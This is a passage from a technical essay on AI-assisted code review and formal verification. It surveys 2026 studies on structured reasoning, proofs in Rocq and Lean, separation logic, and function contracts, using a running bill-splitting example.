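Bouras and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts and found descriptions that left out edge cases, blurred important differences or generalized wrongly from the first passes of a loop. In a second kind of error, the description was correct and contradicted the requirement, but the model ignored it because the code looked like what the requirement asked for. For split, the model would write "the shares may add up to less than the total" and then approve the code anyway. A solver comparing a formula with the reference specification can't make this second kind of error.

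### Premises and traces across a repository

Contest programs fit on a page or two, while a reviewer of real code has to find the relevant parts of a large project. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested a looser kind of structured reasoning on that task. The agents could search and read a repository and run small scripts of their own to check how Python behaves, but they couldn't run the repository's code.

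The main task was to decide whether two patches for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests in the repository. This is a weaker requirement than the equivalence of relational Hoare logic, because the patches may differ on any input that no test uses. An agent using ordinary reasoning could explain its answer however it liked. For "semi-formal" reasoning, it had to fill in a template with:

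- premises saying what each patch changes,
- a claim for each test about whether it passes with each patch, supported by a trace of the code,
- a counterexample if the patches differ,
- a conclusion that follows from the claims.

Two patches for Django, a Python web framework, were supposed to print the last two digits of a year. Using ordinary reasoning, the agent concluded that both print 76 for the year 476. But the first patch calls `format`, which is normally a built-in Python function. The file defines its own function with that name, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patch crashes. The agent with the template discovered this by looking up the definition. Sistla and colleagues' agent had made a similar mistake when it assumed that two functions were opposites because of their names.

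Ugare and Chandra collected 170 difficult pairs, including patches that looked alike but gave different test results. With Claude Opus 4.5, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, while the average number of steps rose from 10 to 28. Most of the improvement was on equivalent pairs:

| | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 78.0% | 78.6% |
| Template | 93.0% | 82.9% |

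These percentages fit a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If that was the set, the template removed 15 false alarms but reduced missed differences only from 15 to 12. As with HoarePrompt, the structure helped mainly by reducing the model's objections to correct code. For a reviewer approving a refactoring, a missed difference is the more serious error.

A second experiment compared 200 patches written by a coding agent, half of them correct, with the reference solution for each bug:

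| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, patches only | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A simple measure of text similarity scored 73%, using the cutoff that worked best on the same patches. Letting Opus explore the repository helped only when it also had the template. The template roughly doubled the number of steps here too, so it may have worked partly by making the agent keep looking. An ordinary review also has no reference solution to compare the patch with.

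The other two tasks had smaller or less certain results. In fault localization, the agent gets a failing test from a Java project and must name the faulty lines. A prediction counts as correct only if its top five guesses cover all of them. The template improved results by 5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 5 to 12 according to its introduction. On questions about how code behaves, Opus 4.5 scored 87% with the template, about 9 points more than without it. But there were only 15 questions, and a language model graded the answers using experts' marking schemes.

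Ugare and Chandra's error analysis contradicts their claim that an agent completing the template can't skip cases or make unsupported claims. Some agents assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. Others guessed how an outside library behaved from the names of its functions, or found a real difference and wrongly dismissed it. Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate, which normally means something that a separate program can check, but they scored only the final yes or no. They acknowledge that an agent may reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

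Still, a completed template would be a good starting point for an outside check. It contains specific claims, such as that a certain test passes with the first patch, and anyone with a working copy of the project can run that test. Checking a few claims at random would also show how often the agent invents its traces.

### Code outside the reviewer's view

Even an agent that can open any file reads only part of a large project, so its conclusions depend on assumptions about the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, ask what it means for such a conclusion to be right. In their first example, a C function saves the address of a field called `a`, overwrites the structure containing it with zeros, and returns the first element at the saved address. If `a` is an array stored inside the structure, the function always returns zero. If `a` is a pointer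 to memory elsewhere, the overwrite doesn't change that memory, and the function may return something else. The definition of the structure, which would settle the question, is in another file.

They call each way of filling in the missing code a completion, and the set of completions that one is willing to consider a completion model. There are then two rules:

- A claim that something can happen, such as a crash, is correct if it happens in at least one completion in the model.
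- A claim that something always holds is correct only if it holds in every completion in the model.

Suppose a reviewer sees split but not the code that calls it. Whether the reviewer is correct to say that split can divide by zero then depends on whether the callers it assumes include one that passes n = 0. The precondition n ≥ 1 plays a similar role in a Hoare triple, but it is written down, while a language model's assumptions about missing code usually aren't.

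The result depends heavily on which completions are allowed. Liu and colleagues discuss an AI-generated report to cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The report warned that copying a string could overflow a 40-byte buffer. The line before the copy checks the string's length, and a cURL developer asked why that check wasn't enough. The check works if the function that produces the string reports its length correctly and marks where it ends. The function does both in the real cURL, so the warning is wrong there. But if any code that compiles is allowed, the function could return 40 characters with no end marker and report a length of 20. The copy would then overflow, and the warning would count as correct.

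They expose such assumptions by having a system try to build a complete program in which the reported bug occurs. The reader can then see what the bug requires. If it requires a function that returns the wrong length for a string, a developer will probably dismiss the report.

A review's conclusion can follow from the code the reviewer saw, given reasonable assumptions about the rest, and still be false of the actual project, where the missing code already exists. A reviewer of cURL needs to be right about the actual project. If it could have opened the missing file, being correct under some completion, or some way of filling in the missing code, is not enough. Completions are more useful for code that nobody has written yet, such as future callers of a library.

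A reviewer can demonstrate a bug by building one program in which the change fails, but approving the change as safe requires an argument that covers every way the surrounding code could be completed. A verifier handles this by proving the code correct under stated preconditions and then checking that each caller satisfies them.

### Knowing the rule and reasoning from it

In the tests of HoarePrompt and the template, the model could compare the code with a written requirement or a set of tests. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) varied how much the model knew about what the code should do. A logic bug breaks a rule that the software should follow, often without causing a crash or anything else that automated tools detect. Anthropic calls such a rule an invariant, a broader use of the word than in "loop invariant". For split, one invariant would be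 that the shares must add up to the total.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment, which used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from compression software (three from zstd and one from Brotli). Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code without the fix and submitted inputs meant to trigger the bug. A bug counted as rediscovered if the faulty and corrected versions gave different results on one of those inputs. In the blind trials, the model had to work out the violated rule from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers gave it the rule.

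The team compared four methods. In agentic code review, the model explores the code and looks for bugs. In an informal correctness proof, it writes an argument that the code is correct, but no proof assistant checks the argument. The third method is fuzzing with a model's help. The fourth is symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs that lead to each path.

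| Method | Bugs found, code only | Bugs found, code and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of which the engine confirmed |

Differences of three bugs and one bug are too small to rank review and informal proof. The gap between the columns is much larger. With informal proofs, Mythos 5 missed 13 bugs when it had only the code and found all 13 once it knew the rule. It must have been able to follow the code well enough to find them, but it seems not to have known that the code was doing something wrong. The same thing happens when a reviewer sees that split gives three people 33 cents each and approves it because nobody said the shares had to add up to 100.

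This result overstates how much an ordinary specification would help. The researchers supplied the one rule they knew the code violated, which also told the model roughly where to look. A real specification for SQLite would contain many rules, most of which the code would satisfy. A fairer trial would include the violated rule among 50 that the code satisfies. If the model still found 20 bugs, the benefit would come from knowing the rules, but if it fell back to 11, much of the benefit would have come from the hint.

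The scoring was also more lenient than code review. The team ran each method three times per bug, allowed up to 1,000 inputs per run and counted a single success as a rediscovery. The scoring didn't penalize wrong inputs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would have had to read. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had reasoned correctly about the rule, but with up to 3,000 attempts per bug, some successes may have been lucky.

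Without a rule to check, a fuzzer can't recognize a wrong answer unless the program crashes. Even with the rule, fuzzing found only one bug, so the inputs that trigger these bugs are probably rare or need a particular structure. In the symbolic-execution trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. An outside check that fails this often is of little use for finding bugs, although its two confirmations are stronger evidence than the model's claims alone.

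The team also ran blind agentic review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. So a better model can infer many of the rules that an older one would have needed written down. Newer models could also have read about more of the bugs, since all 21 were public. To look for memorisation, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the source code. This sensible check can't rule out that a model remembers a fix only when it sees the code. Memorisation is less of a problem when comparing Mythos 5's blind and informed trials, because the model had the same training in both, unless the rule itself reminded it of the bug.

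### When a proof assistant checks the steps

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, has had a different experience with proofs. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the company as saying that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review, but that the same kind of model found them when asked to construct proofs about the C++ code in Rocq.

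There is a plausible reason for this. Suppose a model tries to prove in Rocq that the first version of split returns shares that add up to the total. After the routine steps, it still has to prove that n·(total div n) = total. In English, the model could write "n shares of total/n make the total" and move on, but Rocq won't accept that step for whole-number division. The model has to account for the remainder, and in trying to do so it finds the missing cent.

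The account is a company's case report about its own method, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the proof assistant. A proof takes far more work than an ordinary review, and a model that spent as long rereading the code might have found some of the same bugs. A proof also needs a theorem, so somebody must first write down what the code should do. That resembles Anthropic's informed trials, in which plain review found 20 of the 21 bugs.

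Category Labs has been verifying the riskiest parts of Monad since early 2025. Its main example is a feature called reserve balance, which helps the system agree on transactions and execute them in parallel. The company presents this as a case where verification can catch design faults but miss others when the real code differs from the verified model. Any "proved" verdict therefore depends partly on the code matching the model.

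Other projects have found many bugs in a similar way. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line. To check that each copy matched the original, they tested it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, covering 16% of the interpreter, and the project has produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

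Proof work found real bugs in these projects, but we can't tell from them how many a plain review by the same model would have found. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) add in *The proof is in the spec* that finding bugs this way doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point holds regardless. If an AI model writes the specification, the Lean copy of the code and the proof, all three can share one misunderstanding of what the users wanted.

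A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. The same model would receive the same code, written theorem and token budget in three conditions: reviewing the code in prose, writing an informal proof, and writing a proof that Rocq accepts. Half the programs should be correct, so that the test measures false alarms and wrong approvals as well as bugs found. If most of the benefit comes from having the theorem, the model will find similar numbers of bugs in all three conditions. Even then, the approvals in the third condition would be more useful, because a developer could check the proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

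## Large programs, shared memory and outside services

So far split has taken two numbers and returned a list, without touching anything else. The code that companies review often changes stored data, shares memory with other code and calls services that someone else runs. Suppose a new version pays the shares straight into accounts. For a total of 10 and two people, it runs this:

```
credit(a, b):
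    a.balance := a.balance + 5
    b.balance := b.balance + 5
```

Suppose a program adds 5 to the balance of account a, then adds 5 to the balance of account b. A reviewer approves it and writes, "Each balance rises by 5." This is true if a and b are different accounts. If they hold 10 and 20, they end at 15 and 25. But both names can refer to the same account, which programmers call aliasing. If that account holds 10, the first line raises its balance to 15 and the second raises it to 20. The balance has risen by 10, so the reviewer's claim is false.

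Hoare's assignment rule makes an incorrect program seem correct here, which is the dangerous kind of error. Let A and B be the starting balances, so that the postcondition is a.balance = A + 5 ∧ b.balance = B + 5. If we work backwards as if a.balance and b.balance were separate variables, we get a.balance = A ∧ b.balance = B, which is true by definition. The rule therefore seems to prove a false claim. Substitution works only if assigning to one variable leaves all the others unchanged.

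A verifier can avoid the mistake by treating memory as one large table h, in which h[a] is the initial balance stored at a. After both lines have run, the balance at a is h[a] + 5 if a and b are different accounts and h[a] + 10 if they are the same. The reviewer's claim holds only if the accounts are different, so its weakest precondition is a ≠ b.

That condition does not appear in the two lines of code. The callers may always pass different accounts, but a reviewer who relies on this has made an extra assumption, and a translator that adds a ≠ b without reporting it will hide that assumption. A weaker claim, that the bank's accounts together hold 10 more than before, is true with or without aliasing. The billing team should decide whether one person may receive both shares.

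### Frame conditions and separation logic

In Dafny, the reviewer could write the full claim like this:

```
method Credit(a: Account, b: Account)
  requires a != b
  modifies a, b
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) + 5
  ensures b.balance == old(b.balance) + 5
```

Here `old` means the value at the start of the method. The `modifies` clause is the frame condition, which allows the method to change only `a` and `b`, so every caller can conclude that all other accounts stay the same.

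Inequalities become clumsy as the number of accounts grows. Ten accounts need 45 of them, one for each pair, and a linked list of unknown length has no fixed number. Separation logic, which Reynolds, O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds the condition into the notation. The assertion a ↦ 10 describes a piece of memory with a single cell, at address a, that contains 10. The separating conjunction P \* Q means that the memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and Q true of the other. The reviewer's claim becomes

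{a ↦ 10 \* b ↦ 20} credit(a, b) {a ↦ 15 \* b ↦ 25}

If a and b are the same account, the memory can't be split this way, so the precondition is false and the triple guarantees nothing. Anyone verifying code that calls credit therefore has to prove that the accounts are separate. With an ordinary "and", a ↦ 10 ∧ b ↦ 10 would describe one cell with two names, which is the case the reviewer overlooked.

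The frame rule then extends a small claim to a large memory:

If {P} S {Q}, then {P \* R} S {Q \* R}.

R can be any statement about the rest of memory, provided S doesn't assign to a variable that appears in R. If a third account c holds 70, adding c ↦ 70 to both sides proves that it still holds 70 afterwards. The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic also means that S touches only memory that P describes or that S allocates. The rule would fail with "and" in place of \*, since c might be another name for a.

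A reviewer's claim that "nothing else changes" therefore takes little extra work to prove once someone has proved what credit touches. This kind of local reasoning scaled to large programs long before language models could write proofs. By 2015, Infer, Facebook's automatic tool based on separation logic, was finding hundreds of bugs a month in the company's mobile apps. It looks only for certain kinds of bug, such as memory errors, and doesn't check whether the app does what it is meant to do.

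Aliasing is also a good topic for the reviewer tests described earlier. After the reviewer commits to "each balance rises by 5", the tester asks for the final balance when both names refer to an account holding 10. A reviewer that follows the code will answer 20.

### Two runs at the same time

Even with separate accounts, credit can fail if two copies of it run at once. Adding 5 to a balance takes three steps: read the balance, add 5 and write the result back. If two copies each add 5 to an account that holds 10, they can both read 10 before either writes. Both then write 15, so the account holds 15 instead of 20.

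The ordinary triple for each copy is valid because it describes a run in which nothing else accesses the memory. Two sequences of three steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only the two in which one copy finishes before the other starts give the right balance. With ten steps each, there are 184,756 interleavings. Tests easily miss the problem because the steps are so fast that the copies seldom overlap.

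Concurrent separation logic extends the method to programs like this. Writing S₁ ∥ S₂ for two pieces of code that run together, its basic rule is:

If {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ \* P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ \* Q₂}.

Two copies that pay into different accounts own separate memory, so a verifier can check each one on its own. Two copies that use the same account can't both own it under \*, so the program needs a lock. The lock owns the account at first. A copy takes ownership of the account when it acquires the lock and gives it back when it releases the lock. Refined versions of the logic also let many copies share an account as long as all of them only read it.

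A 2026 Rocq proof in this style covers the whole compiled kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, under any interleaving of eight processors, devices, interrupts and power failures. AI models can also find timing bugs without a full proof. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's toolkit for building agents. The model used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on timing).

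### Code that the verifier can't see

If split sends its payments through another company's service, the verifier has no code to examine for that part. Someone has to write down how the service behaves, and the proof is only as good as that description. A natural first attempt for a payment of 5 to an account holding x is:

{balance = x} pay(5) {(ok ∧ balance = x + 5) ∨ (error ∧ balance = x)}

Suppose the program calls `pay` again whenever it gets an error. Under this description, a verifier can prove that a payment that eventually succeeds raises the balance by exactly 5. On a real network, the service may carry out the payment and then lose the reply. The program gets an error, pays again, and the balance rises by 10. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the service never loses a reply.

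A more realistic description lets the balance after an error be either x or x + 5. The verifier can now refute the claim, and the counterexample is the lost reply. One fix is to give both requests the same identification number so that the service can discard the duplicate. This adds an assumption about the service, which someone has to check in its documentation or by testing.

If a database guarantees that transactions behave as if they ran one after another, a reviewer can reason about each transaction alone. Many databases also offer faster settings with weaker guarantees. Under some of these, two transactions can read the same balance and one can overwrite the other's update. The setting may be in a configuration file that the change doesn't touch, so the same code could lose money at one company but not at another.

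A claim that two programs behave the same can depend on a hidden assumption about compiler options. Runtime Verification, the company where Tolmach and Klaus work, compared C code from the Linux kernel with a version rewritten in Rust, and a fuzzer found an input on which they differed. The C code multiplies an image's width, height and bits per pixel, and the product can be too large for a 32-bit integer. The kernel is built with an option that makes the number wrap around in a defined way. The company's test setup had left this option out, so the compiler optimized the code differently. Restoring the option removed the difference. A reviewer's statement that a rewrite "changes no behaviour" therefore applies to the code as a particular project compiles it.

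Fuzzing can also find faults in the parts that a proof assumes to be correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a Lean-verified implementation of the compression library zlib. jmason.ie (2026), a blog that quotes the results, reports 105 million runs with no memory errors in the application code, which is a strong result. The fuzzer did find two bugs, both outside what the proof covered. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses and that the proof assumed to be correct.

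Developers can replace some assumptions with proofs. For Category Labs' reserve balance feature, engineers began the proof from a design document, before anyone had written the code, and found their first bug within weeks. According to the company's website, category.xyz, that proof covered only a model of the balance checks. The engineers later proved that the actual C++ function is equivalent to the model. Outside developers can't prove this equivalence for a service whose code they can't read.

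Keeping the arithmetic apart from the outside calls also helps. If split only calculates the shares and a separate function sends the payments, the proof that the shares add up to the total needs no description of the network. The reviewer can then list the sending function's assumptions, such as "the payment service discards duplicates", as separate claims to test.

### Contracts between functions

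A solver can't handle a large program as one formula, but a verifier can check it function by function. Each function gets a contract, made up of its precondition and postcondition. The calling code must make the precondition true, and the verifier then reasons about the call from the contract alone, as Dafny does with tests.

Suppose a function called settle takes the total out of a customer's account, calls split and pays out the shares. The verifier checks split once against its contract and checks settle using only that contract. If someone later rewrites split and it still meets the contract, settle needs no new proof. The verifier can also check thousands of functions at the same time, since no check has to wait for another.

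The drawback of relying on contracts is that one wrong contract affects everything that depends on it. Suppose `split` lives in an outside library and its contract specifies that the shares add up to the total. The verifier can't see the body, so it assumes the contract is correct. It then proves that `settle` loses no money and that a monthly report relying on `settle` balances to the cent. Both proofs follow correctly from the contract, but both conclusions are wrong when 100 cents are divided among three people.

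A contract that contradicts itself is worse. Suppose the contract for split guarantees both that every share equals total div n and that the shares add up to the total. When settle calls split(100, 3), the three shares are 33 each, so the verifier can conclude that 99 = 100 and then prove anything about the rest of settle.

If the verifier has access to the body of split, it will reject the false promise. But it will accept "every share equals total div n", which is true of the original code. The verifier will then fail on settle, because it can't prove that no money disappears. A developer might reasonably blame either function, because the code alone doesn't determine which should handle the leftover cent. If a model writes each contract from the function's own body, it will tend to write down whatever the code does, including the bug.

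### Deriving contracts from the callers

Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, try to avoid this by working out what the rest of the program requires of a function. Their system starts at the program's entry points. For each function there, a language model writes a contract in English, using the function's code and background knowledge such as the C standard. It also writes what the function requires from every function it calls. The system then moves to those functions and continues downward. In the case of split, settle takes the whole total from the customer, so the model would probably require the shares to add up to the total.

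When several functions call the same one, the system has to merge their expectations. If caller i expects {Pᵢ} F {Qᵢ}, the basic rule is:

P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

So F must accept the inputs of any caller and meet the expectations of all callers at once, which can be too strict. Suppose one caller uses split for bills and needs no share to be negative, while another uses it for refunds and needs no share to be positive. Under the merged contract, every share would have to be zero. A precise contract would tie each expectation to its own inputs, as (P₁ ⇒ Q₁) ∧ (P₂ ⇒ Q₂). Ding and colleagues say that their formula only illustrates the idea and that the model does the merging, including resolving conflicts, so whether the merging is correct depends on the model.

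Their main example comes from CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters or symbols, which wrongly excludes keywords such as `nullptr`. When a model wrote the contract from the function's body alone, it copied the mistake. When the model also used the callers, the contract required the function to recognize all the standard keywords, and the function failed it. The callers probably explain only part of the improvement, because the list of keywords comes from the C standard.

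A language model also judges whether each function meets its contract. It works through the function's body in small blocks, much as HoarePrompt does, and describes in English what must hold after each block. It assumes that every function called in the body meets its own contract. For a loop, it guesses the postcondition first and then looks for an invariant that supports it. An SMT solver can check conditions that are precise enough to translate into formulas, but the model does most of the judging.

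Ding and colleagues support this choice with a small experiment in which Claude Code predicted the results of functions from a Rust benchmark on random inputs. It was right in 438 of 444 cases. But a contract has to hold for every input, and that is harder to judge than the result for a single input.

Because the model can be wrong, the system tries to trigger each suspected bug by running the whole program. It gets up to ten attempts to write a test, and it reports only the bugs that it manages to trigger. For the compiler, it compiled test programs with both CCC and the established compiler GCC and compared the results. The system examined four programs, all written by coding agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

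| Program | Lines of code | Functions | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, a C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a machine-learning library | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating system | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP, a database engine | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |
| Total | 277,000 | 8,549 | 522 |

One bug in VibeOS resembles the one in split. A function that checks whether another computer responds always fails if the time limit is under 10 milliseconds, because whole-number division rounds the number of attempts down to zero. The run on all four programs took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 400,000 tokens per function.

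The number of bugs is less impressive because 339 of the 522 came from CCC, a compiler already known to be unreliable. Regehr (2026), who studied CCC's correctness, cites earlier tests in which it miscompiled 14 of 101 random C programs generated by one tool and 5 of 101 generated by another. Ding and colleagues describe CCC as well tested, but the tests they list for it are unit and integration tests. A project that people have maintained for 20 years would probably yield far fewer bugs.

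An ablation suggests that the method itself helped find bugs. A simpler version, which generated contracts from the function bodies and had the model judge directly whether the code met them, found 57 bugs in CCC, compared with 339 for the full system. But it lacked both the callers' expectations and the step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

Testing confirms a bug most reliably when the result can be compared with that of a trusted program, such as GCC. Without one, the system compares the result with its own specification. If that specification misstates the intended behaviour, the system could report correct behaviour as a "confirmed" bug. The study doesn't report how many suspected bugs the system failed to trigger or how many real ones it missed.

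That last number matters most for approvals. Ding and colleagues say their system isn't sound, so a function that passes may still be wrong. The system also handles only sequential code.

The way the system handles changes fits code review well. After a change, it reads the commit message to learn what the developer wanted and looks for functions that should have changed but didn't. It then rechecks the functions that changed, those with a new contract and those that call a function with a new contract. If a developer writes "support refunds" and edits the function settle but forgets split, this search might find split, which a review limited to the changed lines would never show. The evaluation covers only runs on whole programs, so how well the search works is still untested.

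### Crash-freedom proofs for existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem instead kept machine-checked proof but settled for a much narrower claim. They worked with libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. These libraries come with fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to the library and check whether it crashes.

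According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned these tests into theorems, each stating that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. A fuzzer tries only some of those inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries.

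The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian. It gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines, but OpenNET's total is more consistent with its figure for the single program, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to 143 million.

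While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the proofs are therefore about repaired code and don't apply to older copies still in use. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

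Crash freedom is a weak specification. The first version of split never crashes for n ≥ 1, so it would pass. Anthropic's later study of logic errors used bugs of a kind that seldom causes a crash, so a proof of crash freedom would not rule out most of them.

The theorem also covers failed assertions, however, so it can address more than crashes. If a fuzz test for split ended with `assert sum == total`, the theorem would cover the missing cent as well. A reviewer's claim could also become part of the proof if it were written as an assertion in the test. Proving it could be much harder than proving that the program doesn't crash, because the proof would have to account for what the numbers mean as well as where the program reads and writes.

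### How much the model of the machine matters

These theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. The model assumes that there is a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, that Linux behaves in a certain way, and that the program has all its libraries built in. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and load the standard C library separately.

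*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much work verification takes in a more common setting. The project has a Lean proof about a complete run of a program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, with the standard library glibc. Before its own code begins, even a simple program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this setting as it would with RISC-V and musl, the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used. Glibc's function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the project's chosen processor, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl on RISC-V.

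The resulting theorem applies only if the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. It specifies how every run that reaches the program's own code must end, but it allows a run to crash while glibc is starting up. A developer who read only that someone had "verified the binary" would be unlikely to guess these limits.

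As Keles explains, a proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler or on a description of the programming language. The mistake with the missing compiler option couldn't arise in the same form, because the proof is about the instructions the compiler produced. The proof still depends on a model of the processor and a model of how Linux runs a program, and people have to check both.

### What still limits proofs about large programs

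Until recently, the main objection to proving properties of existing software was the labour. Ding and colleagues note that FSCQ, a verified file system, took several researchers about a year and a half. A controller for managing computer clusters, built with a framework called Anvil, took around two and a half person-months and at least four lines of proof for each line of code. Proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks show that this objection no longer holds in general. Libexpat and many other libraries in OSS-Fuzz parse files and manipulate pointers, so the proofs also weaken the argument that these features make real code too messy to prove anything about.

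A few results go beyond crash freedom. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described proofs of security properties for the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover the unmodified code of Signal's reference library, compiled for ARM processors. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

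Those proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specifications. Nobody has to read the proofs, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to review, and a mistake in them could undermine the result. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the program handles one-to-one sessions and messaging but doesn't include the entire library.

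Size still limits proofs of richer claims. Ding and colleagues wrote that no automatic verifier could handle the four programs they studied. The October proofs are consistent with that, because they concern much smaller programs and a claim that needs no contract written for each function. CCC alone has 143,000 lines, and a proof that it compiles C correctly would need a precise account of what every C program means. Concurrency is a separate limit. The xv6 proof shows that a verifier can handle many processors at once, but xv6 is a small system designed to be easy to understand.

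A proof about machine code applies to one program file, and every merged pull request produces a new file. If Claude can reuse most of the old proof after a small edit, a company could ask for a new proof with each change. If most edits break the proof in many places, the company may have to settle for one proof per release. For code review, it would therefore be more useful to know how much work it takes to repair a proof after a typical change than how much work the first proof takes.

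Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties of which program someone has verified. An AI reviewer should do the same when it approves a change, because "verified" could mean almost anything. If the reviewer writes "On a single thread, no input under 64 MB crashes this build", the developer has a claim to check and can see that nobody has yet looked at whether the shares add up.

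## Code whose intended behaviour was never written down

Checking whether the shares add up is useful only if somebody wants them to. So far the billing team has had a written rule for split: the shares add up to the total, and no two differ by more than a cent. Many changes come with much less than that. Suppose the developer's only instruction was "divide the bill fairly". For 100 cents and three people, at least three results fit:

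| Program | Result | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34, 33, 33 | The first total mod n people get total div n + 1, and the others get total div n |
| B | 33, 33, 34 | The last total mod n people get total div n + 1, and the others get total div n |
| C | 33, 33, 33, with 1 kept back | Everyone gets total div n, and the company keeps total mod n |

A verifier can prove that each program satisfies the postcondition in its own row and violates the other two. These nine verdicts would all be correct, but we still couldn't tell from them which program the billing team wants.

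A reviewer's description of the code is as easy to check as before. "The company keeps the leftover cents" is true of program C and false of program A. The approval is harder to check because it also depends on what the code was meant to do. The reviewer can still reject a version that returns 34, 34, 33, because it violates all three candidate postconditions. For programs that satisfy at least one, the reviewer can make its approval conditional: "This is correct if the company is meant to keep the leftover cents." The verifier then checks the code against that condition, and the billing team says whether the company is meant to keep the cents.

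Without a written postcondition, a reviewer may enforce its own reading of the request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports that models frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Requests that allow several correct results probably add to the problem. For example, if a request to split 100 into three nearly equal whole numbers doesn't specify their order, a reviewer that expects 34, 33, 33 may report 33, 33, 34 as a bug.

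Some gaps in a request are harmless. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) calls a description inexact if it leaves out details that don't matter, and ambiguous if it allows a reading that nobody intended. If the billing team doesn't care who gets the extra cent, "fairly" is inexact, and programs A and B are both right. If the team would be angry to find the company keeping customers' money, "fairly" is also ambiguous. The reviewer can't tell which case applies from the word alone and needs another source to find out.

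### Asking the person who wanted the code

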